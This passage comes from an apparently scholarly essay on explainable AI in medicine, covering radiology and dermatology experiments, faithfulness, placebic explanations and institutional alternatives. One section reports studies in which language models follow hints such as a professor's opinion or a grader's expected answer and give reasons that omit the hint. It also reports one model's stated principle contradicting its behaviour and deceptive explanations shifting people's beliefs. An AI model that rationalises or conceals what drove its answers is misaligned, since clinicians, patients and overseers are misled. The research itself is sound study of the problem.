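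One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4, each in a different format. The standard format gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, with a short comment on each. A chain of thought explained step by step how the findings led to a single diagnosis.

Radiologists who received the chain of thought were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the standard format, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who received the differential diagnosis. The table shows how often each format was right and how often radiologists followed it. It gives ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with correct explanations from cases with incorrect ones.

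| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists to find and correct GPT-4's mistakes. The last column supports this only when the chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis. Radiologists shown the chain of thought followed wrong advice about as often as those given hardly any explanation. They also accepted right diagnoses about as often when the explanation was faulty (94.0 percent) as when it was correct (90.8 percent), which suggests that they were not judging the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning.

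Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in about one more case in 20 when asked to reason step by step than in the standard format, which could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points. The researchers tried to remove this effect by adjusting statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, and the chain of thought still helped more. In a second analysis, they looked only at cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three formats, and the chain of thought had no significant effect. That analysis leaves out many cases, including some in which advice might have mattered most, so it doesn't show that the format made no difference.

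The radiologists did not achieve complementarity either, because GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Both experiments found that a written explanation can make people more likely to accept correct advice. When the advice was wrong, written reasons misled the lay people in the dermatology experiment more often than a bare prediction did, but this was not true of the radiologists.

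The most likely reason is what the participants already knew. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the dermatology paper's lead author, Orson Xu, suggests that experts check an explanation against what they already know, whereas less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows masses in the liver can look for them, but an untrained person who reads that a mole has an irregular border may start to see one, since few borders are perfectly regular.

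The experiments also generated their explanations differently. In dermatology, a classifier made the prediction and a separate language model then wrote reasons for it, even when the prediction was wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have given the text a confident tone. In radiology, GPT-4 produced both the diagnosis and the reasons, and asking for reasons changed the diagnosis. Only the dermatology experiment varied the explanation while holding the prediction constant, so it is the better test of what explanations add.

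Experts respond differently to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 percent accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7 percent with explanations added. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did not change. The hospital could not tell from an average gain of this size whether explanations would help its own oncologist.

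Timing may matter as well. In the dermatology experiment, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice first and later reconsidered their answer with it hidden. The two halves ended up about equally accurate, but seeing the advice first tended to make people more deferential by Xu and colleagues' measure. The largest increase, 19 points, was among physicians who read written explanations. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis and barely helped afterwards. Together, these findings suggest that early advice influences people more, so whether it helps depends on whether it is right.

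### Explanations that let people check the answer

Fok and Weld propose that explanations lead to complementarity to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI states whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If it only answers "yes", people have to trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also highlights the path, they can quickly check whether the path crosses a wall.

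The path helps because checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are quick to check but can take an enormous amount of time to find with any known method. The person can accept the paths that work and spend her time on the mazes where the AI failed. The two can then do better together than either alone, even if the AI is less accurate than she is.

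Checking an AI's explanation does not always show whether its answer is right. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the AI's reason is wrong, but there might still be another way out. Similarly, if an oncologist finds a mistake in the reasons for a dose, the dose could still be right.

Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. They judge that the explanations in five of these let people verify the answer, and all five led to complementarity. These five tests involved the maze, trivia questions and questions about texts. Of the other 24 tests, only three led to complementarity, including the two by Bansal and colleagues, but in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had the same effect without explanations.

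This pattern is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results had been published. Borderline cases are easier to classify when the outcome is known. A better test would classify the explanations before running the experiments.

The theory suggests that feature attributions are unlikely to improve joint performance. A chart can show that age and weight raised the recommended dose, but nobody can tell from it whether the dose is right. At best, it may reveal an obvious mistake, such as a missing kidney result. No explanation could let the oncologist verify the dose before treatment, because whether it is right depends on how the patient will respond.

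She can still check parts of the argument for it. If the explanation cites last week's kidney result, she can open the record, and if it cites a trial, she can check whether the trial included patients over 70. Fok and Weld accept that how much someone can verify depends on the person as well as the task. This fits the difference between the radiologists and the lay people, who received similar kinds of text but could check different amounts of it.

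### What an explanation is worth to an ideal user

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, it may contain nothing useful, or people may be using it badly. In their 2025 paper *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman use decision theory to help tell these apart. They ask how much an explanation could improve the results of an ideal decision-maker, who always makes the best use of the information she has:

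*value of the explanation = best expected result with it − best expected result without it*

Suppose again that only two doses are possible and that the system is right for 80 of 100 patients. An ideal doctor who sees only the recommendations would follow all of them and get 80 right.

Suppose an explanation shows whether the system used each patient's latest kidney test result. The system used it for 70 patients and was right about 68 of them. It didn't use it for the other 30 and was right about only 12. An ideal doctor would follow the system for the 70 and choose the other dose for the 30, which would be right for 18 of them. She would be right about 86 patients in total, six more than if she had followed the system for all 100.

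If the numbers were slightly different, with the system right about 60 of the 70 and 20 of the 30, the explanation would not change the ideal doctor's decisions. It would still show when the system was less reliable, but following the system would be the better choice in both groups.

The hospital could compare the ideal result with what its doctors achieve. If the explanation could raise the total to 86 but doctors who see it get only 80 right, then training or a clearer display might help. If the explanation's value is zero, no training will make it useful for this decision. The calculation can also weight some mistakes more heavily, for example by treating an overdose as twice as bad as an underdose.

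An explanation's value to an ideal doctor depends on what else she knows. If she had the patient's full record and could run the system as often as she liked, she could work out an attribution chart herself and would learn nothing new from being given one. Such a chart is useful to real doctors because they have limited time, attention and ability to calculate. A high ideal value therefore shows that an explanation could help doctors, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

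The measure also helps explain the dermatology results. If a language model's explanations are equally convincing for every prediction, their fluency gives an ideal user no reason to trust one prediction more than another. She would use the explanations only as a list of features to look for in the photograph. The lay people seem to have treated fluency as a reason to agree.

### Is better teamwork an epistemic goal?

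Whether better joint performance is an epistemic goal depends on what the loss in the formula measures. In the radiology experiment, success meant more correct diagnoses, which is an epistemic success. In the cancer example, success might mean that more patients survive or that fewer lose the feeling in their fingers. Correct beliefs about the dose help the hospital achieve this, but they are not the goal itself.

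Even when the goal is a correct diagnosis, an explanation can be useful to a doctor without helping her understand the AI. It might make her look at the scan for another minute and notice a shadow that the explanation didn't mention, so that she and the AI perform better together.

Ferrario and colleagues connect joint performance with justified belief in another way, by applying Durán's computational reliabilism to the person and the AI as a single process. On this view, a patient is justified in accepting the pair's conclusion if the two work together reliably, and a history of complementarity is evidence that they do. The patient doesn't need to understand the system or see an explanation of its output. But an explanation that improved the oncologist's decisions would still give the patient better grounds for belief.

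They treat complementarity as only one kind of evidence, because it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pair to be reliable. If the dosing system never made a mistake, an oncologist who always followed it would be perfectly reliable, but the pair could not do better than the system alone. A poor doctor and a poor system could do better together than apart and still make mistakes with half their patients. An average can also hide failures in a particular group, such as patients with weak kidneys.

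The oncologist also cannot use complementarity to decide what to do about the patient in front of her, because measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and she does not yet know the right answer for this patient. A good record is a reason to rely on the pair in general, but their performance may decline if the software is updated or the hospital starts treating different kinds of patients.

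Ferrario and colleagues also want researchers to report what better performance requires. In the radiology experiment, the chain of thought averaged 189 words, three times as many as the standard format. That much reading may be worthwhile for a difficult scan, but an oncologist who had to read as much about every routine dose might start to skip the explanations, including the few that would have changed her mind.

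## Must an explanation be true of the system to serve these purposes?

Suppose the dosing system's screen reads "Full dose: last week's kidney test allows it", but the system never used that test. The explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't correctly describe what produced the output. The dose might still be right, and the oncologist or her patient might still find the explanation useful.

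### Three ways to be unfaithful

| Failure | What the screen says | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| False about the system | "Last week's kidney test allows the full dose." | It never used the test |
| True but misleadingly partial | "The system considered her age and weight." | It did, but gave far more weight to which clinic had referred her |
| True about the world but not about the system | "The cancer has reached her lymph nodes, and trials favour the full dose in such cases." | It gave the lymph nodes no weight |

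An explanation can leave things out without being faulty. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, point out that a complete account of a model and its training data would be incomprehensible, so any account people can understand is only approximately correct. An omission misleads when it gives people wrong expectations. Someone who reads an explanation that mentions only age and weight would expect a similar patient from another clinic to get the same dose, but that patient might not. Mattioli and colleagues warn that selective explanations allow "fairwashing", in which an explanation makes an unfair system look fair.

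A true statement about lymph nodes is unfaithful only if the screen presents it as the system's reason. The statement would be accurate under the heading "Evidence about this dose", and probably more useful to the patient than a description of the system's calculation.

### What a false explanation can still do

The false sentence about the kidney test could help the oncologist question the recommendation. She might open the patient's record, see that the kidneys are working less well, and keep to her reduced dose. The sentence could help her even though the system ignored the test, because her question is about the patient.

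But the same sentence could stop her from asking. If she is busy and reads that the system has taken the kidneys into account, she may not check them herself. Even if she checks everything mentioned on the screen, she can't learn from a false explanation where the system tends to go wrong.

People who contest a decision have more to lose from a false explanation. The woman the health authority refused a nurse needed to know that its records still showed her son at her address. If the refusal letter had said that she didn't need help with dressing, she would have asked her doctor to confirm in writing that she did. But the program had already counted that need in her favour, and the mistake about her son would have stayed in the file.

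A false reason could occasionally win her the appeal. If a tribunal let the authority rely only on the reason in its letter, the doctor's evidence would refute that reason and the refusal would be overturned. But the appeal would not correct the mistake behind the refusal, so the authority could run the program again and refuse her because of her son.

A false account of the software may do little harm to emotional preparation, which depends mostly on facts about the treatment. A patient might feel calmer because her oncologist says the system compared her with thousands of women her age. If that is false but the warning that treatment may numb her fingers is accurate, she can still plan her sewing and recognise the first tingling. But if a nurse mentions halfway through treatment that the system was trained mostly on data from younger men, the patient may start to doubt the rest of what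 she heard, including the advice to ring the hospital if she has a fever.

A false account can't show which values drove a recommendation. If a patient reads on the screen that the system weighed survival against feeling in her fingers, when it considered only survival, she may accept the full dose because she thinks the recommendation took her hands into account. In the sepsis example, the parents could check whether the advice suited them without knowing the hospital's threshold, but to find out what the hospital's priorities are, they need a true account of the system or of the people who set it up.

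In teamwork, an unfaithful explanation could still help the oncologist tell right advice from wrong, though only by accident. Suppose a language model writes its reasons for each dose after the dose has been chosen, and the text tends to become vague when the dose is unusual. If unusual doses are more often wrong, the vagueness would be a useful warning even though the text didn't describe how the dose was calculated. A hospital would have to test whether this pattern held, and the next update could remove it. Without such a pattern, fluent reasons for wrong answers do harm, as happened when lay people judged skin marks.

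### Do empty reasons work?

An explanation can also contain no information. Research on such explanations goes back to an experiment in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people about to use a copying machine at a New York university and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or a placebic one, which has the form of a reason but adds no information ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

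| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Placebic | 93% | 24% |
| Real | 94% | 42% |

The second column shows that the empty reason had no effect when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues had predicted this, because they expected people to pay attention once a request took some effort. The results therefore don't show that any reason will do, though people often cite the first column as proof of that.

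The groups were also small, with 15 people in each, so the gap between 60 and 93 percent amounts to five people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, Gelman (2024) combines both sizes of favour and finds that the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5 to 50 percent, with a standard error almost as large as the difference. He also discusses a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), which reports three more studies at copying machines. People agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening. Two of the studies also compared these requests with Langer's, and neither reproduced her result.

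The first test with an AI system was smaller still. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. A third of the participants saw no explanations, a third saw real ones, and a third saw placebic ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm". The groups that saw real and placebic explanations gave similar trust ratings, mostly higher than those from the group that saw none. Four of the ten people in each of those two groups chose the salad, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

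Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group, and they describe the results without testing them statistically. The placebic explanations also had some content. Users read in one of them that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for their mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

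A later experiment measured what people learned as well as how they felt. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked people recruited online to solve chess puzzles with a computer assistant that recommended moves, and then to solve more without it. One group received no explanations, another received placebic ones ("This move is the most advantageous"), and a third received explanations they could reuse ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). Participants scored higher for solving a puzzle quickly and in few moves.

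| Explanations | Score with the assistant | Score alone afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7% |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21% |
| Usable | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2% |

In the final test, people who had received usable explanations did significantly better than those who had received placebic ones, but not significantly better than those who had received none. The three groups were about equally satisfied, so the data don't support the abstract's claim that any explanation is more satisfying than none, which Shymanski and colleagues had expected. The results suggest that a satisfaction survey can miss the difference between an explanation that teaches something and one that doesn't.

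Other studies found that explanations can reduce trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), neither meaningful nor random explanations raised people's reported trust, and both lowered it when the system was 97 percent accurate. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that even full explanations of a trustworthy system reduced trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex.

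So empty reasons persuade people only sometimes. Agreeing to chemotherapy is more like granting a large favour than a small one, so a patient may well notice that "because the algorithm calculated it" explains nothing. An empty explanation is harder to recognise when it is a fluent paragraph full of correct medical terms, which language models write easily.

### How faithful is the written reasoning of language models?

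A model rationalises when it writes reasons for an answer that it reached in some other way. Researchers can't read off from the text whether this has happened, so they change something and watch the result. The most common test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B.
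3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

If the model switches to B after reading about the professor, but its explanation cites only chemistry, the explanation leaves out something that changed the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers in 25 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39 percent. Young repeated the test with 498 questions on twelve models whose trained parameters are public. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint 70 percent of the time, with rates for individual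 models ranging from 40 to 90 percent.

| Hint | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 54% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer as correct | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79% |

The higher figures don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. Young's hints were more explicit, and even the figure for DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, rose from 39 to 75 percent. The result also depends on how the reasoning is classified, since a second method gave 83 percent overall for the same cases instead of 70. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint and matched the hinted option by chance.

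The professor's opinion is the hint that matters most for a hospital. An oncologist who types "I was thinking of four fifths of the dose" gives the model the same kind of hint. If the model agrees and supports her plan with facts about the patient's age and kidneys, she may take its answer for an independent second opinion when it partly reflects her own.

She will usually read only the final answer, which reveals less than the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 88 percent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29 percent of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a related paper, counts 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55 percent of these, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 12 percent it mentioned the hint in neither.

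Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models were right 86 to 92 percent of the time. When the question ended with a hint that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did. Because the hint was so explicit, the models may have treated it almost as an instruction. That could excuse their following it, but their explanations still gave other reasons for the answer.

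Afolabi and colleagues also had the models explain their answers step by step, then blanked out one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10 percent of the steps changed the answer when removed. They take this as a sign that the explanations were often unfaithful, but a faithful explanation could give the same result. If three findings each support a diagnosis on their own, removing one would not change it. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study the closest so far to a solution for measuring faithfulness in medicine, and notes that nobody has extended it from multiple-choice questions to free text.

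A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its explanations are faithful. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of clinical decision support, found that correct answers often had less faithful reasons than incorrect ones. It also found that a model can give the same answer every time while its reasons vary or come after the fact. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a model's explanations are faithful by testing only its answers.

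### Explanations that predict what a model will do

These tests look for something that the model left out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation reveals. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts what the first will say about another patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

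*gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)*

If the second model predicts correctly 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the score is 0.3. A score of 1 would mean that the model always predicted correctly with the explanations.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's explanations of its own answers also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack.

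But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictor models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Anyone who relied on the stated principle would have been wrong about the model's values.

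The two kinds of result are compatible, because an explanation can contain useful clues about most cases and still omit the one influence that mattered in a particular case, which someone contesting the decision needs to know. Larger models may not solve the problem. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and found that each doubling in size went with a 12-point rise in how often the edit worked. But Young found no strong link between size and acknowledging hints, and Mayne and colleagues found one in some families of models but not among the commercial ones. The figures may differ for models released since Afolabi's and Mayne's groups ran their tests.

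### Explanations designed to soothe or persuade

An explanation manipulates someone when it changes what she feels or does by bypassing her judgment. Eiband and colleagues quote the researcher Adrian Weller's worry that a company might offer an empty explanation "as a psychological tool to soothe users". In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

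This can happen without anyone intending it, because a chatbot trained on patients' ratings of how reassured they felt could learn to write whatever reassures them, true or not. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that when a user expects an explanation, presenting a model's account of its own answer as one is a dark pattern, meaning a design that misleads users. The title overstates the case, since the results from Mayne and colleagues show that such accounts carry some information. But a user who can't tell the informative accounts from the misleading ones still has reason to want a warning.

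Leaving out a painful truth is easier to defend than stating a falsehood. Suppose a woman with incurable cancer has chosen comfort over further treatment, and asks why the hospital's system predicted that chemotherapy would fail. Her doctor could tell her how far the cancer has spread, and add that the prediction was partly based on the two years since she cancelled a scan that would probably have caught the disease in time. The case for leaving out the scan is that everything else he says is true, every explanation omits something, and the scan can't affect any decision she has left. Mentioning it would only add regret to her last weeks, as the tactful participants who played doctors in *Empathy in Explanation* seem to have recognised.

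The reply from autonomy is that the doctor can't know that the fact is useless to the patient. She may want to tell her sister not to cancel her own scans, or to settle something with her husband, who drove her to work that day instead. She may simply want to understand how her life went. The doctor has made a judgment about her life that was hers to make, and she can't object because she doesn't know he has made it.

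He can first ask her whether she would rather talk about how the illness got this far or about what happens next. If she chooses what happens next, leaving out the cancelled scan respects her decision. If she asks directly whether the scan made a difference, he can no longer avoid the subject without deceiving her.

Software that talks to patients could follow the same rule. The hospital should publish the rule, because patients can't see what a program omits and the same omission may affect thousands of them. A rule against raising past mistakes unless the patient asks would still work if every patient knew about it, but a rule of saying whatever gets patients to accept the recommended dose would not.

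## Can these purposes be served without explaining the system?

A patient who wants to know what chemotherapy may do to her fingers can ask her oncologist or a nurse. If their answers prepare her for treatment, her need for preparation is a reason to give her time with them rather than to require that the hospital's dosing system be explainable.

If a doctor, an institution or a document can serve one of these purposes, that purpose is a reason to provide the substitute rather than to require that the system be explained. Krishnan makes this substitution argument about justified belief and discrimination, but it also applies to non-epistemic purposes.

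A substitute for explaining the system has to be available in practice. A hospital whose nurses have five minutes per patient can't rely on them to prepare patients emotionally. Even when a substitute is available, that only counts against *requiring* explanations, so a hospital may still offer them if they are easy to provide and do some good.

Some questions can be answered only by examining the system. If the oncologist wants to know whether last week's kidney result affected the dose, someone has to at least change the result and run the system again. But people can find out what the drug does, or how the hospital tested the system, without examining how it handled a particular patient.

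### Explaining why a hospital relies on a system

*Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) proposes giving doctors an institutional explanation of why they should rely on a system in their own work. This explanation covers how the designers developed and tested the system with its users, how the institution will check it over time, and which values shaped it.

A system can do well in the laboratory and fail in a clinic. Google's program for detecting eye disease in people with diabetes was about 90 percent accurate on well-lit, centred photographs. Many photographs from clinics were dark, blurred or off-centre, and the program sometimes couldn't read them, which made it a burden to nurses.

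Reasons for relying on a system can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted a program from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives at the time. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed, and the original reasons no longer held. An institutional explanation should therefore include the date the next audit is due.

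Their best example is a neural network that predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction was accurate, because hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, but doctors thought it was wrong and largely ignored the system. A feature attribution would only have confirmed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. The doctors needed to know that the predictions applied only to patients who received the usual care for their condition. Otherwise, a hospital might send patients with asthma home because of their low scores, depriving them of the care that reduced their risk.

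However, people have to discover such a pattern before they can document it, and explanation methods are one way to find it. Theunissen and Browning think post hoc explanations are useful, but only when doctors already have institutional grounds for relying on the system.

They also tell of a woman whose cancer was gone after gruelling chemotherapy. Staff pressed her to have another round because a system predicted that it would make the cancer much less likely to return. They couldn't tell her how the engineers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, or when anyone had last evaluated it. An institutional explanation would have answered these questions. But she also needed staff who would listen as she weighed the lower risk against the misery of more chemotherapy.

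Theunissen and Browning, following the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, compare explanations to consent forms, which work only because patients already trust medicine, with its long training, licensing and peer oversight. The comparison also weakens the case for institutional explanations that companies or hospitals write about themselves. A patient who distrusts the hospital has little reason to believe its account of its own software, so she would need the results of an outside audit.

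Another weakness of institutional explanations is that every patient gets the same one. Buijsman accepts that information about a system's goals, performance and biases can help people object to its use, but points out that it doesn't let them challenge the reasoning behind a single decision. This information also may not help users decide when to rely on the system. He cites a 2019 experiment in which people told that a system was 95 percent accurate agreed with it 81 percent of the time, while those told it was 60 percent accurate agreed with it 75 percent of the time.

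### Giving the system a different role

Buijsman proposes changing what the system does. He thinks hospitals should avoid systems whose output is the final decision or something close to it, because doctors can only follow or overrule such systems. He would instead give an opaque system a role that lets a person explain the final decision without referring to the system. The first three columns of the table summarise his examples. The last column adds what may still lack an explanation.

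| Setting | What the system does | What a person can explain | What may stay unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Suggests possible diagnoses and tests that would reduce uncertainty | The diagnosis, from the test results | Why it didn't suggest a test that would have caught the disease |
| Breast screening | Reads scans independently of one radiologist; women have further tests if either finds something suspicious | The final diagnosis, from the further tests | Why it flagged a scan that looked normal to the radiologist |
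| Health insurance | Approves claims with high scores; an employee assesses the rest without AI | Why the company rejected a claim | Why a valid claim had to wait for an employee |

These designs also reduce over-reliance, because the person making the final decision has no AI verdict to copy. According to Buijsman, the breast screening design found more cancers and saved a lot of work.

The gaps in the last column matter less than an unexplained diagnosis or rejection would, but they can still be serious. Buijsman acknowledges that false alarms in breast screening can be very harmful, and that the sepsis design depends on doctors staying good at choosing tests.

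The dosing system has the kind of role he warns against, since its output is the dose. The hospital could instead use it to point out facts that deserve another look, such as an old kidney test, and leave the dose to the oncologist. She could then explain her choice fully. But in the trials, patients did better on the system's doses than on doses doctors chose alone. If doctors can't match those results when the system only points out facts, the new role would make decisions easier to explain but leave some patients worse off.

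### Reasons for allowing an opaque system

Hospitals and governments also owe the public reasons for using AI. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure argues that decisions affecting people's vital interests need public reasons, which are available to everyone and compatible with a shared political idea of justice. He concludes that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify algorithmic decisions. Maclure accepts that individuals are often opaque too, but thinks institutions such as courts and review boards make up for this by giving reasons openly.

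Da Silva (2023) replies in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that institutions can do the same for AI. Ethics boards oversee trials, regulators review safety and effectiveness, and public health systems compare costs and benefits before they fund a product. These steps produce reasons for or against using a system, even if nobody can follow its calculations. Da Silva defends using opaque systems, at least lower-risk ones, if they undergo rigorous performance testing and review by such bodies. He thinks doctors should also tell patients that a system is opaque and mention any odd results from audits.

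Da Silva imagines a system that keeps performing well on varied groups of patients and gives better advice than the average doctor. An analysis with SHAP, another feature attribution method, then produces a bizarre account of which inputs mattered. He would investigate but keep the system on the market. This is reasonable if the evidence of good performance is that strong. He admits that critics often find regulators' standards too low and that some products escape review, but replies that drugs have the same problems and that the remedy is better regulation. Until regulation improves, a strange explanation may be one of the few warnings a hospital gets.

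Da Silva doesn't require disclosure of a system's values, and he treats respect for patients' preferences as a separate issue from explainability. A dosing system could therefore pass his tests even if nobody told patients that it considered only survival.

His reply works best if Maclure is asking for reasons to allow a system, and less well if people need reasons for individual decisions. Even if the health authority's program passed every test, the woman who was refused a nurse would still need to know about the outdated entry for her son. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) suggests a different substitute for explanation in credit scoring, where the lender would justify its decision with the facts of the case and the relevant rules, without explaining how the model works. A justification like this would help the woman if it listed the facts that actually decided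 her case.

### Are explanations ever ethically useful?

Scott Robbins, who devised the Catch-22 about explaining diagnoses, has since argued more broadly against post hoc explanations of individual outputs. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, Robbins (2025) divides outputs into those that people can verify independently and those they can't. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show whether it was right. People can judge a chess move by whether it helps to win the game. But nobody can verify that a job applicant was the best candidate, because even if she does well, someone else might have done better. Robbins also counts generative AI's output as non-verifiable, since a text can serve its purpose without being "correct", although people can check the claims in it.

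Robbins argues that explanations have no ethical value, whether or not the output can be verified. If a doctor can order a biopsy, she already has all the control over the diagnosis that an explanation could give her. If nobody can verify the output, people have to evaluate the considerations behind it, and a post hoc explanation is only a guess at these. Robbins compares it to asking outsiders to work out a hiring committee's reasons from the applications and the result, without speaking to the committee. He accepts that explanations can have epistemic value, for example by pointing researchers to an unknown sign of skin cancer. Where interpretability is required, he recommends avoiding opaque models.

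*When is explainable AI useful?* claims in its online abstract that there is "no intersection between explanations offered by xAI and ethically useful explanations". The published article's abstract claims only that xAI explanations are unlikely to have any ethical value.

The first half of the argument doesn't cover outputs that people could verify but don't. Doctors take a biopsy when a system classifies a mole as cancerous, but they may not if it classifies a melanoma as harmless. An explanation might then be the only sign that something is wrong. The dosing system's outputs are non-verifiable by Robbins's definition, because nobody can find out how the same patient would have done on a different dose.

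An engineer can test an explanation by changing an input and rerunning the system, even when the output can't be verified. Robbins compares explanations of such outputs to translations from a language that nobody else can read, but a traveller who knows no German can test translated directions by following them. As Robbins says, an explanation can't prove that a system used no bad reasons. The system might, for example, use a combination of innocent-looking facts that stands in for race. But an explanation can still reveal a bad reason, which is ethically useful to the person that reason would have harmed.

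His conclusion is nearly right about emotional preparation, which mostly requires facts about the treatment, and largely right about values, which attribution charts don't show. It is wrong about questioning, as the example of the ignored kidney result shows.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) supports Robbins on contesting decisions, with the point that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. This objection doesn't apply to a counterfactual explanation produced by rerunning the real program. The evidence on whether explanations help teamwork is too mixed to justify a general requirement to provide them or to show that they never help.

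### Four medical systems

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) compares four experimental systems using published studies. None of those studies examined the effects on patients, but the systems help show where substitutes for explanation might work.

One system listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests without giving reasons. On recorded calls, it recognised more cases than dispatchers did, and faster, though a larger share of its alarms were false. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers didn't recognise significantly more cases with its alerts than without them. Hildt suggests that poor training, false alarms and the lack of explanations may have contributed, but nobody has studied the causes. Better training might therefore work as well as explanations. Dispatchers have only seconds to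 decide, so any explanation would have to be very short, such as the caller's words "he isn't breathing".

In the second example, three neural networks looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, each with an accuracy of over 82 percent. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network, and it is unclear whether the networks or LIME caused the differences. A doctor who has to tell a patient that he has early Alzheimer's should discuss his symptoms and what is likely to happen next, rather than base the conversation on the regions LIME highlights.

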